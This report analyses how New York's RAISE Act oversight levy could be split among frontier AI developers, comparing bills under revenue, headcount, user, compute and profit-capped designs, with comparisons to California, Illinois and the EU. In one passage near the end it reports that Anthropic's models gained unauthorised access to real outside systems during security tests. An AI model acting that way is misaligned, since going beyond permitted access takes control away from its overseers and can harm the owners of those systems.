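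As with Ofcom's fee, if the fee were based on worldwide revenue, every state that copied New York would count the same sales again. Basing it on revenue earned in the state would avoid that, and DFS has collected fees on a local base for decades.

The banks' method has an advantage for a new office that cannot yet know which developers will take up its time. DFS could begin by splitting its costs by revenue, then add a charge for time once it had a year or two of records of staff hours. The time charge would also make a developer with many incidents pay more than one of the same size with few.

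### Before the first bill

The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A compliance guide from later that month, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, says assessment payments "require attention" but gives no rate, measure or due date. DFS does not appear to have published any of these either, so a developer that registers in December 2026 does so without knowing the total to be divided or how its share will be calculated.

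The total will probably be modest at first. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). More staff were to follow, and DFS employees who specialise in technology and cybersecurity were already working on the Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

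The charge starts on 1 January 2027, and DFS charges insurers by fiscal years that begin on 1 April. If it does the same here, the first RAISE assessment will also cover only three months. Taxpayers or the department's other payers have presumably covered the cost of building the portal and hiring the first staff before then.

It is harder to decide which costs belong to AI developers. Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent, told legislators in February 2026 that DIGIT would be a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", which is a wider scope than the RAISE Act's. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, also described it as a stand-alone office that DFS would support. If its staff spend half their time on AI developers, developers should pay half the staff costs. "Indirect costs" can also include a share of the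 department's rent, lawyers and computer systems, and somebody has to decide how large that share is.

Insurers have sued New York over this kind of decision. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that the New York Insurance Association had spent five years suing the state for using section 206 assessments to fund programmes unrelated to insurance. The association said the practice had grown.

AI developers have less protection than the insurers had. Section 206 limits the insurance charge to expenses "solely attributable" to regulating insurance, and the RAISE clause lacks that wording. The Act also does not require the office to publish a budget. The office's yearly report, due from 2028, must cover incidents and recommended changes to the law.

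Some of the money for oversight will come from other sources. The state has opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. It has $55m in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Its work could lower the assessment. New York's attorney general, who sues for penalties, announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The assessment probably will not make developers pay for the lawsuits against them, since DFS sets it to recover the cost of administering the Act, but the wording is open to dispute.

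### Federal attempts to override the state

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first version, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. The order also created an AI Litigation Task Force to bring the cases. A White House official told Spangler in September 2026 that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

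An executive order cannot cancel a state law on its own. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. In late November 2026, the National Law Review's guide still told developers to prepare for the January deadline.

A court could also strike down the fee and leave the rest of the Act in force, because the Act provides that its other parts survive if one is found invalid. The office would then keep all its duties but have no dedicated income, and the state would have to fund the work from its own budget or leave it undone.

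Under the Act, the office can decide that a federal rule on reporting incidents is at least as strict as New York's. A developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. This would save developers some paperwork, but they would still owe the assessment.

### California, Illinois and the European Union

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and has the same thresholds as New York's. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the law assigns oversight to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 does not charge developers, so the state budget presumably pays for the office to receive and read their reports.

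Two states with the same thresholds have made opposite choices about who pays. One reason may be that they assigned oversight to different kinds of agencies. DFS has long recovered its costs from the firms it regulates, while an emergency agency has no regulated industry to bill.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent compliance audits to requirements like California's, according to The Paypers. If developers hire their own auditors, as companies usually do, they will pay for much of the checking without any levy. Each will pay for its own audit, so nobody has to choose a tariff base. But the auditor will depend on the developer for its income, which raises a stronger form of the worry that regulators go easy on the banks that pay them most.

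The first version of New York's RAISE Act also required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The amended Act drops this requirement, and *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, the governor's announcement of the changes on EIN Presswire, describes the DFS office as part of the agreement. In effect, the state replaced a service that each developer would have bought for itself with one that they all pay for together. This probably costs developers less and makes the checking more independent, but the cost has to be divided among them.

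The European Union charges online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act but included no such fee in its AI Act of 2024. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models using public money. OpenAI could therefore owe a Digital Services Act fee for ChatGPT as a search engine but no fee for supervision of the underlying model.

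The AI Act adjusts one kind of charge for firm size. Makers of some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from an outside body, and the Act requires those bodies to charge smaller firms lower fees. The fees pay for the certification and do not fund the regulator.

### Proposals for levies

Few proposals for AI oversight specify a base and a rate. The nearest predecessor to New York's charge was SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Early versions would have created a Frontier Model Division and let it charge fees, including one for filing a safety certificate, up to the reasonable cost of its work. The bill set no rate and no measure of firm size. A fee per certificate would have been close to a flat fee, which is the most regressive design, but the bill covered only models that cost more than $100m to train, so their developers could probably have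 afforded it.

Anthropic and others objected to creating the division, more because of its powers than its fees, and legislators removed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the rest of the bill the following month. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

Newsom's objection applies to any fee that uses the same threshold. If a small model can need as much oversight as a large one, its developer should pay something too. A defender of the threshold could reply that a regulator has to begin with some group of developers and can add others later if they cause problems. New York's office can recommend changes to the Act in its yearly report.

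Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a much larger levy on revenue in an interview with the news site Axios in May 2025. Under this "token tax", perhaps 3% of what companies earn from the use of their models would go to the government. He wanted the money redistributed to people who lost out as AI took over their work, not spent on regulators.

On revenue of $10bn, a 3% tax would raise $300m, while the rate of about 0.025% that Ofcom expects to charge online platforms would raise $2.5m. The tax could change prices and might push some customers towards models that are not sold. An oversight fee at Ofcom's rate would have no noticeable effect on prices or customers' choices, so the argument that levies will slow the industry has little force against it.

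But neither charge would raise money from a developer with no AI revenue. A company that releases its model for anyone to download may earn nothing from it directly, even if many people use it.

International oversight has no equivalent to the New York clause. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, recommended a global fund for AI, but the fund would use public and private donations to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training. An international inspector that depended on donations would have more trouble raising money than the fund, because a developer that gave nothing would benefit from the inspector's work as much as one that paid, and might prefer that the inspector had less money.

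## How different size measures would divide oversight costs among AI developers

New York's Department of Financial Services still has to choose a measure for dividing its AI costs, and that choice could change a developer's bill far more than the size of the budget will. Suppose an oversight body needs $50m a year from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, xAI, Mistral and an invented developer with $20m in yearly revenue. The calculation is this report's own, and no government has proposed this budget or this group of payers. Mistral is French, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026).

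### What the developers disclose

OpenAI had revenue of $10bn in the three months to September 2026, according to an unnamed source cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9bn for the same quarter. It also reports that ChatGPT had about 100m paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies about 1.2bn weekly users.

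Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, before its planned public share sale. It had 5,300 staff at the end of September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and third-quarter revenue of $16.8bn (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have all published results for the same quarter (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026; Meta, 2026; Sriram, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026). Mistral raised €3bn at a valuation of about €21bn (Süddeutsche Zeitung, *Mistral sammelt 3 Milliarden Euro in KI-Finanzierung*), but a valuation is a poor guide to sales.

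The table shows the figures for that quarter, with the kind of source in brackets. A dash marks a gap.

| Developer | Group revenue | AI revenue | Profit or loss | Staff | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0bn (unnamed source) | $10.0bn (unnamed source) | Operating loss of $10.9bn (unnamed source) | – | About 1.2bn a week (estimate) |
| Anthropic | $16.8bn (company) | $16.8bn (company) | Operating loss of $0.6bn (company) | 5,300 (company) | – |
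| Alphabet | $127.6bn (company) | – | Net income of $26.5bn (company) | – | 1bn for the Gemini app, period unstated (company) |
| Meta | $64.6bn (company) | – | Net income of $9.9bn (company) | 66,775 (company) | Over 10m accounts for its Muse agent (company) |
| xAI, as part of SpaceX | $14.6bn (company) | $7.6bn, mostly rent for data centres (company) | Net income of $4.4bn (company) | – | – |
| Mistral | – | – | – | – | – |

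None of these figures is audited. American rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not quarterly results. The best audited figure for any of the AI specialists is therefore Anthropic's revenue for 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts it at $4.59bn, which is less than Anthropic's current monthly revenue.

The table has no column for training compute, because developers rarely publish how much computing power their newest models took.

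To produce bills for everyone, the calculation multiplies each quarterly revenue by four and fills the gaps with round assumptions:

- Mistral has revenue of $400m a year, 1,000 staff and 5m weekly users.
- OpenAI has 7,000 staff, Alphabet 190,000 and SpaceX 20,000.
- Anthropic and xAI have 50m weekly users each.
- The invented developer has 100 staff and 100,000 users.
- Alphabet's AI revenue is everything its cloud division earns ($30.7bn in the quarter), and Meta's is zero.
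- The largest training run took 10^27 operations at each of the five biggest developers, 10^26 at Mistral and 10^25 at the invented developer.

The assumptions about Mistral and the invented developer hardly affect other firms' bills under most measures, because both firms are small. The assumption about Alphabet's staff matters more. If Alphabet had 150,000 staff instead of 190,000, Meta's bill under a charge based on staff numbers would rise from $11.5m to $13.3m.

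### Seven bills under six measures

Except under equal shares, each developer's bill is $50m multiplied by its share of the total tariff base. The seven developers' group revenue totals about $934.7bn a year, so the rate is $53.50 per $1m of revenue. OpenAI, with revenue of $40bn, would pay $2.14m.

| Developer | Equal shares | AI revenue | Group revenue | Staff | Users | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
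| OpenAI | $7.14m | $7.67m | $2.14m | $1.21m | $25.67m | $9.78m |
| Anthropic | $7.14m | $12.88m | $3.59m | $0.91m | $1.09m | $9.78m |
| Alphabet | $7.14m | $23.55m | $27.30m | $32.74m | $21.82m | $9.78m |
| Meta | $7.14m | $0 | $13.82m | $11.51m | $0.22m | $9.78m |
| xAI | $7.14m | $5.83m | $3.12m | $3.45m | $1.09m | $9.78m |
| Mistral | $7.14m | $77,000 | $21,000 | $172,000 | $109,000 | $978,000 |
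| Invented developer | $7.14m | $3,800 | $1,100 | $17,000 | $2,200 | $98,000 |

The next table gives the effective rates, as dollars paid per $1m of group revenue. On this scale, $10,000 is 1%.

| Developer | Equal shares | AI revenue | Group revenue | Staff | Users | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $179 | $192 | $53 | $30 | $642 | $245 |
| Anthropic | $106 | $192 | $53 | $14 | $16 | $146 |
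| Alphabet | $14 | $46 | $53 | $64 | $43 | $19 |
| Meta | $28 | $0 | $53 | $45 | $1 | $38 |
| xAI | $122 | $100 | $53 | $59 | $19 | $168 |
| Mistral | $17,857 | $192 | $53 | $431 | $273 | $2,446 |
| Invented developer | $357,143 | $192 | $53 | $862 | $109 | $4,892 |

Splitting the costs equally would take 36% of the invented developer's revenue and 1.8% of Mistral's. No measure would take more than 0.07% of revenue from any of the five largest developers. OpenAI's largest bill, $25.7m under a charge based on user numbers, would be about 0.2% of its third-quarter loss.

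If oversight costs were divided by group revenue, Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, would pay 82%. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose whole business is AI, would pay 11% between them. If costs were divided by AI revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pay 41%, and Meta would pay nothing because it does not sell its models as a separate line of business.

A charge based on the number of users would be hardest on OpenAI, which has about as many users as Alphabet's Gemini app but less than a tenth of Alphabet's revenue. It would favor Anthropic, whose customers are mostly businesses. More than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, according to Financial Express.

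Under a charge based on the largest training run, the five biggest developers would each pay close to an equal share, even if their runs differed by a factor of two. The smallest firm would pay much less than an equal share, but still about 0.5% of its revenue, nearly a hundred times the rate under a charge based on group revenue.

### Three existing designs

The three designs in the next table come from regulators already described, with their rates scaled to raise $50m. The first charges every developer a minimum of $100,000 plus a flat rate on group revenue, a simpler version of the FCA's method. The second applies FINRA's 2026 income tiers to group revenue. The third charges by number of users and limits each bill to 0.05% of worldwide profit, as the EU does for online platforms. This design assumes Mistral and the invented developer make no profit.

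| Developer | Minimum plus flat rate | FINRA's income tiers | Users with a profit cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2.21m | $1.53m | $0 |
| Anthropic | $3.64m | $3.10m | $0 |
| Alphabet | $27.02m | $28.65m | $47.17m |
| Meta | $13.73m | $14.12m | $0.47m |
| xAI | $3.18m | $2.59m | $2.36m |
| Mistral | $121,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| Invented developer | $101,000 | $1,600 | $0 |

The minimum fee amounts to 0.5% of the invented developer's revenue, which is noticeable but probably bearable. All seven minimum fees together raise only $700,000, so the regulator could halve the fee for very small firms with little effect on what other firms pay.

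FINRA's tiers work almost like a flat rate here. The five largest developers all earn far more than $25bn, where FINRA's last tier begins, so most of their revenue falls into one band. The high rate on income between $25m and $50m, which costs mid-size brokers so much, applies to only $25m of Alphabet's $510bn. A regulator that copied the tiers would take on the complexity of seven bands without much effect on who pays, except for the two small firms. The invented developer pays $81 per $1m of revenue, while Mistral, which is 20 times as large, pays $39. The calculation cuts every FINRA rate by more than 95%, because the seven developers would owe about $1.1bn at the actual rates.

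The profit cap changes the division of costs the most. OpenAI and Anthropic make losses, so Alphabet pays nearly all of their share, which brings its bill to $47m, or 94% of the total. Alphabet could afford this, since it spends about that much on data centres and other capital projects every two hours. But it could object that its rival with more users pays nothing.

On the profits in the table, the caps would also limit the regulator to collecting $52.9m from Alphabet, $19.7m from Meta and $8.8m from SpaceX, or about $81m in total. A larger budget would need public money or a higher cap.

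### How profit misleads

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026, but $72.4bn of it was an accounting charge. The company had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose with the company's valuation. Without the charge, the net loss would have been about $8.3bn, so a cap based on net income would reduce the fee to zero either way. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is nonetheless profitable and that its operations brought in $3.9bn of cash over those six months. Nolan reports that Anthropic also calculates an adjusted profit of $1.6bn, which excludes share-based pay and some donations. Doubling that amount to approximate a full year would give a cap of $1.6m.

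Alphabet's figures move in the opposite direction for the same reason. Its profit for the first nine months of 2026 was $200.9bn on revenue of $357.3bn, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Its business does not normally earn margins that high, so the profit probably includes large gains on investments. In the third quarter Alphabet lost $8.7bn on its shareholdings, which CNBC attributed to its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. A fall in a rival's valuation can therefore reduce the maximum Alphabet could owe for AI oversight.

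A $9.9bn charge for settling lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health reduced Meta's third-quarter profit. Under a profit cap, that charge would cut the most Meta could owe by nearly $5m, or by nearly $20m if the regulator multiplied the quarter's profit by four, as the calculation does.

The smaller figure is the right one because the settlement is a one-time expense. Multiplying the quarter by four counts it four times, which makes Meta's cap look too low. Even with the smaller figure, a company would owe less for oversight in a year when it paid for harm it had caused.

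These swings also affect the regulator's budget. If Alphabet's whole year is as profitable as its first nine months, its cap alone will exceed $100m, compared with $52.9m based on third-quarter figures. SpaceX lost $541m in the second quarter, so its cap based on that quarter's results would have been zero.

### A $500m threshold

New York exempts developers with revenue of $500m or less. That threshold would exempt two of the seven developers, Mistral and the invented one. Under a charge on group revenue, the other five would together pay only about $22,500 more, the amount the two exempt firms would have paid. Under equal shares, each of the five would pay $10m instead of $7.14m.

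The threshold matters most to a firm about to cross it. Suppose Mistral's revenue grows from $499m to $501m, its models are powerful enough to bring it under the law, and nothing else changes. At $499m it would owe nothing under any method. The table shows what it would owe at $501m.

| Method | Bill at $501m | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $8.33m | 1.7% |
| Largest training run | $980,000 | 0.20% |
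| Staff | $172,000 | 0.034% |
| Minimum plus flat rate | $126,000 | 0.025% |
| Users | $109,000 | 0.022% |
| AI revenue | $96,000 | 0.019% |
| Group revenue | $27,000 | 0.005% |
| FINRA's income tiers | $18,000 | 0.004% |
| Group revenue above $500m | $54 | 0.00001% |

With equal shares, $2m of extra sales would cost Mistral $8.3m in fees, so it would do better to turn customers away or delay some invoices until January. Each of its larger competitors would pay $1.67m less once Mistral started paying. Under any fee based on revenue, Mistral's bill would be too small to influence its decision, and far smaller than the cost of its new reporting duties.

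A threshold based on the previous year's revenue also lags in an industry that grows this fast. Anthropic's revenue was $386m in 2024 and $4.59bn in 2025, so a law like New York's would have exempted it throughout 2025. In 2026 it would have counted as a large developer, but a fee based on 2025 revenue would still have missed most of its growth. If the regulator used that $4.59bn for Anthropic and current figures for everyone else, Anthropic would owe about $263,000 instead of $3.59m.

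Regulators could use the latest quarter instead, but those figures are unaudited. The period used also affects the bill. Four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue is $40bn, while its annualised revenue, a projection from recent sales, was about $50bn at the end of both September and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Under a charge on AI revenue, using the higher figure would raise OpenAI's bill from $7.7m to $9.2m.

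### Deciding which revenue comes from AI

AI revenue seems the natural base, because firms would then pay in proportion to the activity that the regulator oversees. OpenAI and Anthropic can report it easily. Alphabet would have to decide how much of its business is AI, and if its figure were too low, its rivals would have to cover the shortfall.

The calculation included all of Google Cloud's revenue, including revenue from renting out ordinary storage and servers. If Alphabet persuaded the regulator that only a fifth of cloud revenue came from AI, its bill would fall from $23.5m to $7.6m. Anthropic's would rise from $12.9m to $20.7m and OpenAI's from $7.7m to $12.3m. The regulator could just as well argue that Google's search business depends on AI. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says its AI investments have increased search queries. If search revenue counted as well as cloud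 revenue, Alphabet would owe $36.6m.

Neither answer is clearly wrong, and a small oversight office would argue about it every year with a company that has many more accountants.

SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue by renting data centres to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists its Grok models and the coding tool Cursor as other sources. A charge on all $7.6bn of AI revenue would bill xAI partly for training done by its competitors. It would also count some money twice. When a bank pays Anthropic for its Claude models and Anthropic spends part of that on renting SpaceX's computers, the same dollars appear in both firms' AI revenue.

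Cloud marketplaces cause more double counting. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a marketplace that keeps $20, Anthropic could report either $100 or $80. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently. If half of Anthropic's sales carried a 20% commission and the regulator let it deduct the commission, its bill would fall by about $1m, and the other developers would pay the difference. A regulator can prevent this by requiring every developer to use the same definition of revenue, which is probably the first rule it should write.

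### Group revenue

Using group revenue avoids these arguments. Listed companies already publish it, investors and auditors scrutinize it, and no firm is likely to shrink its whole business to avoid a fee of 0.005%.

A fee based on group revenue counts income that has nothing to do with AI. About half of SpaceX's revenue comes from rockets and satellite internet, so joining SpaceX roughly doubled the revenue that a regulator would count for xAI, without changing its models. Sriram also reports speculation about a merger with the carmaker Tesla, which would raise the fee again. Supporters of this base could say that a fee should reflect ability to pay and that a group can support its AI business from other profits. That is a reasonable defence of charging Alphabet more than OpenAI, but a weaker one of charging Meta nearly four times as much as Anthropic if Anthropic's models need more of the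 regulator's time.

### Staff who may not be people

Counting staff works for FINRA because American brokers must register the people who sell securities. Nobody registers AI researchers, and a large developer could lower its count by moving them to a subsidiary or using contractors.

Charging by headcount also has a problem specific to AI developers. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can do some of a developer's programming and research. A developer that replaced half its staff with agents would roughly halve its bill. But New York's law requires large developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally, so the regulator would probably have more to check after the change.

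Headcount is a poor guide to a developer's size. Meta's fell by 15% in the year to September 2026 while its revenue rose by 26%. Anthropic earns about $12.7m a year per employee and Meta about $3.9m, so a fee based on headcount would take about three times as large a share of Meta's revenue as of Anthropic's.

### Users, and models that anyone can download

The number of users depends heavily on which product the regulator counts. More than 10m people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts for Muse, Meta's AI agent, while Facebook, Instagram and its other apps have 3.64bn daily users, according to Associated Press' *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). If the regulator counted Muse accounts, Meta would pay $218,000 and OpenAI $25.7m. If it counted daily users of Meta's apps, Meta would pay $30.7m and OpenAI $9.9m. If Meta builds AI features into its apps, the regulator will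 have to decide whether to count everyone who opens Instagram or only those who use the AI features. With the larger count and a profit cap, Meta would pay $19.7m, Alphabet $28.8m and xAI $1.4m.

Revenue and user counts are harder to use as size measures for developers of open-weight models. These developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy. Mistral's business customers, for example, can run its open models themselves, though many prefer to pay Mistral for access or help with maintenance. Mistral gets no revenue from those who do neither, and nobody reports their users to a regulator. A fee based on revenue or users would therefore leave out this use, though the regulator would still have to study what people could do with the models.

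A charge on training compute would apply to open-weight developers. So would a flat fee per model, but a charity or university that released a model would need an exemption from the fee.

### Compute spread over many runs

Of the six measures, training compute is the closest to what a model might be able to do, and New York's law already uses it to determine which developers are covered. It works better as a threshold than as the basis for a proportional charge. A regulator applying a threshold only needs to know whether a developer has passed 10^26 operations, but a proportional charge requires the actual amount from every firm, and there are no published accounts to check those amounts against.

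A charge on the largest run also gives developers a reason to split their training. If OpenAI trained four models with a quarter of the computing power each, its bill would fall from $9.8m to $2.9m, and the other four large developers would each pay $11.5m. The regulator might then have four models to examine instead of one. New York's threshold makes splitting harder by adding later fine-tuning to a model's total. But a developer can also use one model to produce training data for another, and it is unclear which model's total should include that work.

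Charging for all the computing power used in a year would remove the incentive to split. It would also charge for failed experiments and for answering customers' questions, unless the regulator separated them from training. Cloud companies could confirm how much capacity a developer rented, but there is no such outside record for a developer that owns its data centres.

Another limit of using compute to measure size is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing power. Mistral left the race to build the largest model early on, so its lower compute may fairly reflect that its models need less oversight than its rivals'. But in a few years, a training run that counts as small may produce a model that today would need close attention.

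### Whether oversight costs follow size

Every measure except equal shares charges larger developers more, which reflects the cost of oversight only if they are more expensive to oversee. Larger banks are more expensive to supervise, though supervisors' hours rise more slowly than assets. There is little evidence on this for AI developers, because evaluators rarely publish what it costs them to test a frontier model.

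The cost of overseeing a developer is probably only weakly linked to its revenue. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system takes about the same work whoever trained it. The cost should depend more on how many capable models a developer releases, how many dangers the regulator tests for, and how much computing power the tests use. Mowshowitz mentions four recent Anthropic models, while Alphabet, with more than seven times the revenue, pointed to two new Gemini models when it reported its third-quarter results. These counts are incomplete, but they suggest that revenue would poorly predict how many models need testing.

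Incidents do not follow size closely either. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026, or roughly $1.7bn to $2.3bn over nine months, came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. A regulator might spend much of its year on cases like these at one developer and very little time on another of the same size.

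A regulator could charge each developer separately for the work it can trace to that developer. Suppose that evaluating a model costs $2m (an invented figure), and that the regulator carries out ten evaluations a year and splits its other $30m of costs according to group revenue. If Anthropic has four models tested and Alphabet two, Anthropic owes $10.2m and Alphabet $20.4m. If the regulator split all its costs according to group revenue, they would owe $3.6m and $27.3m.

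This design would give developers a reason to release fewer models, or to describe a new model as an update to an old one. It would also be very hard on small firms. If the invented developer released one model that needed testing, it would owe $2m, or 10% of its revenue. The regulator could cap its evaluation fee at 1% of revenue, or $200,000 for this developer, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency may reduce its fee for certifying a vehicle engine. If the regulator divided the remaining $1.8m by group revenue, Alphabet would pay about $1m.
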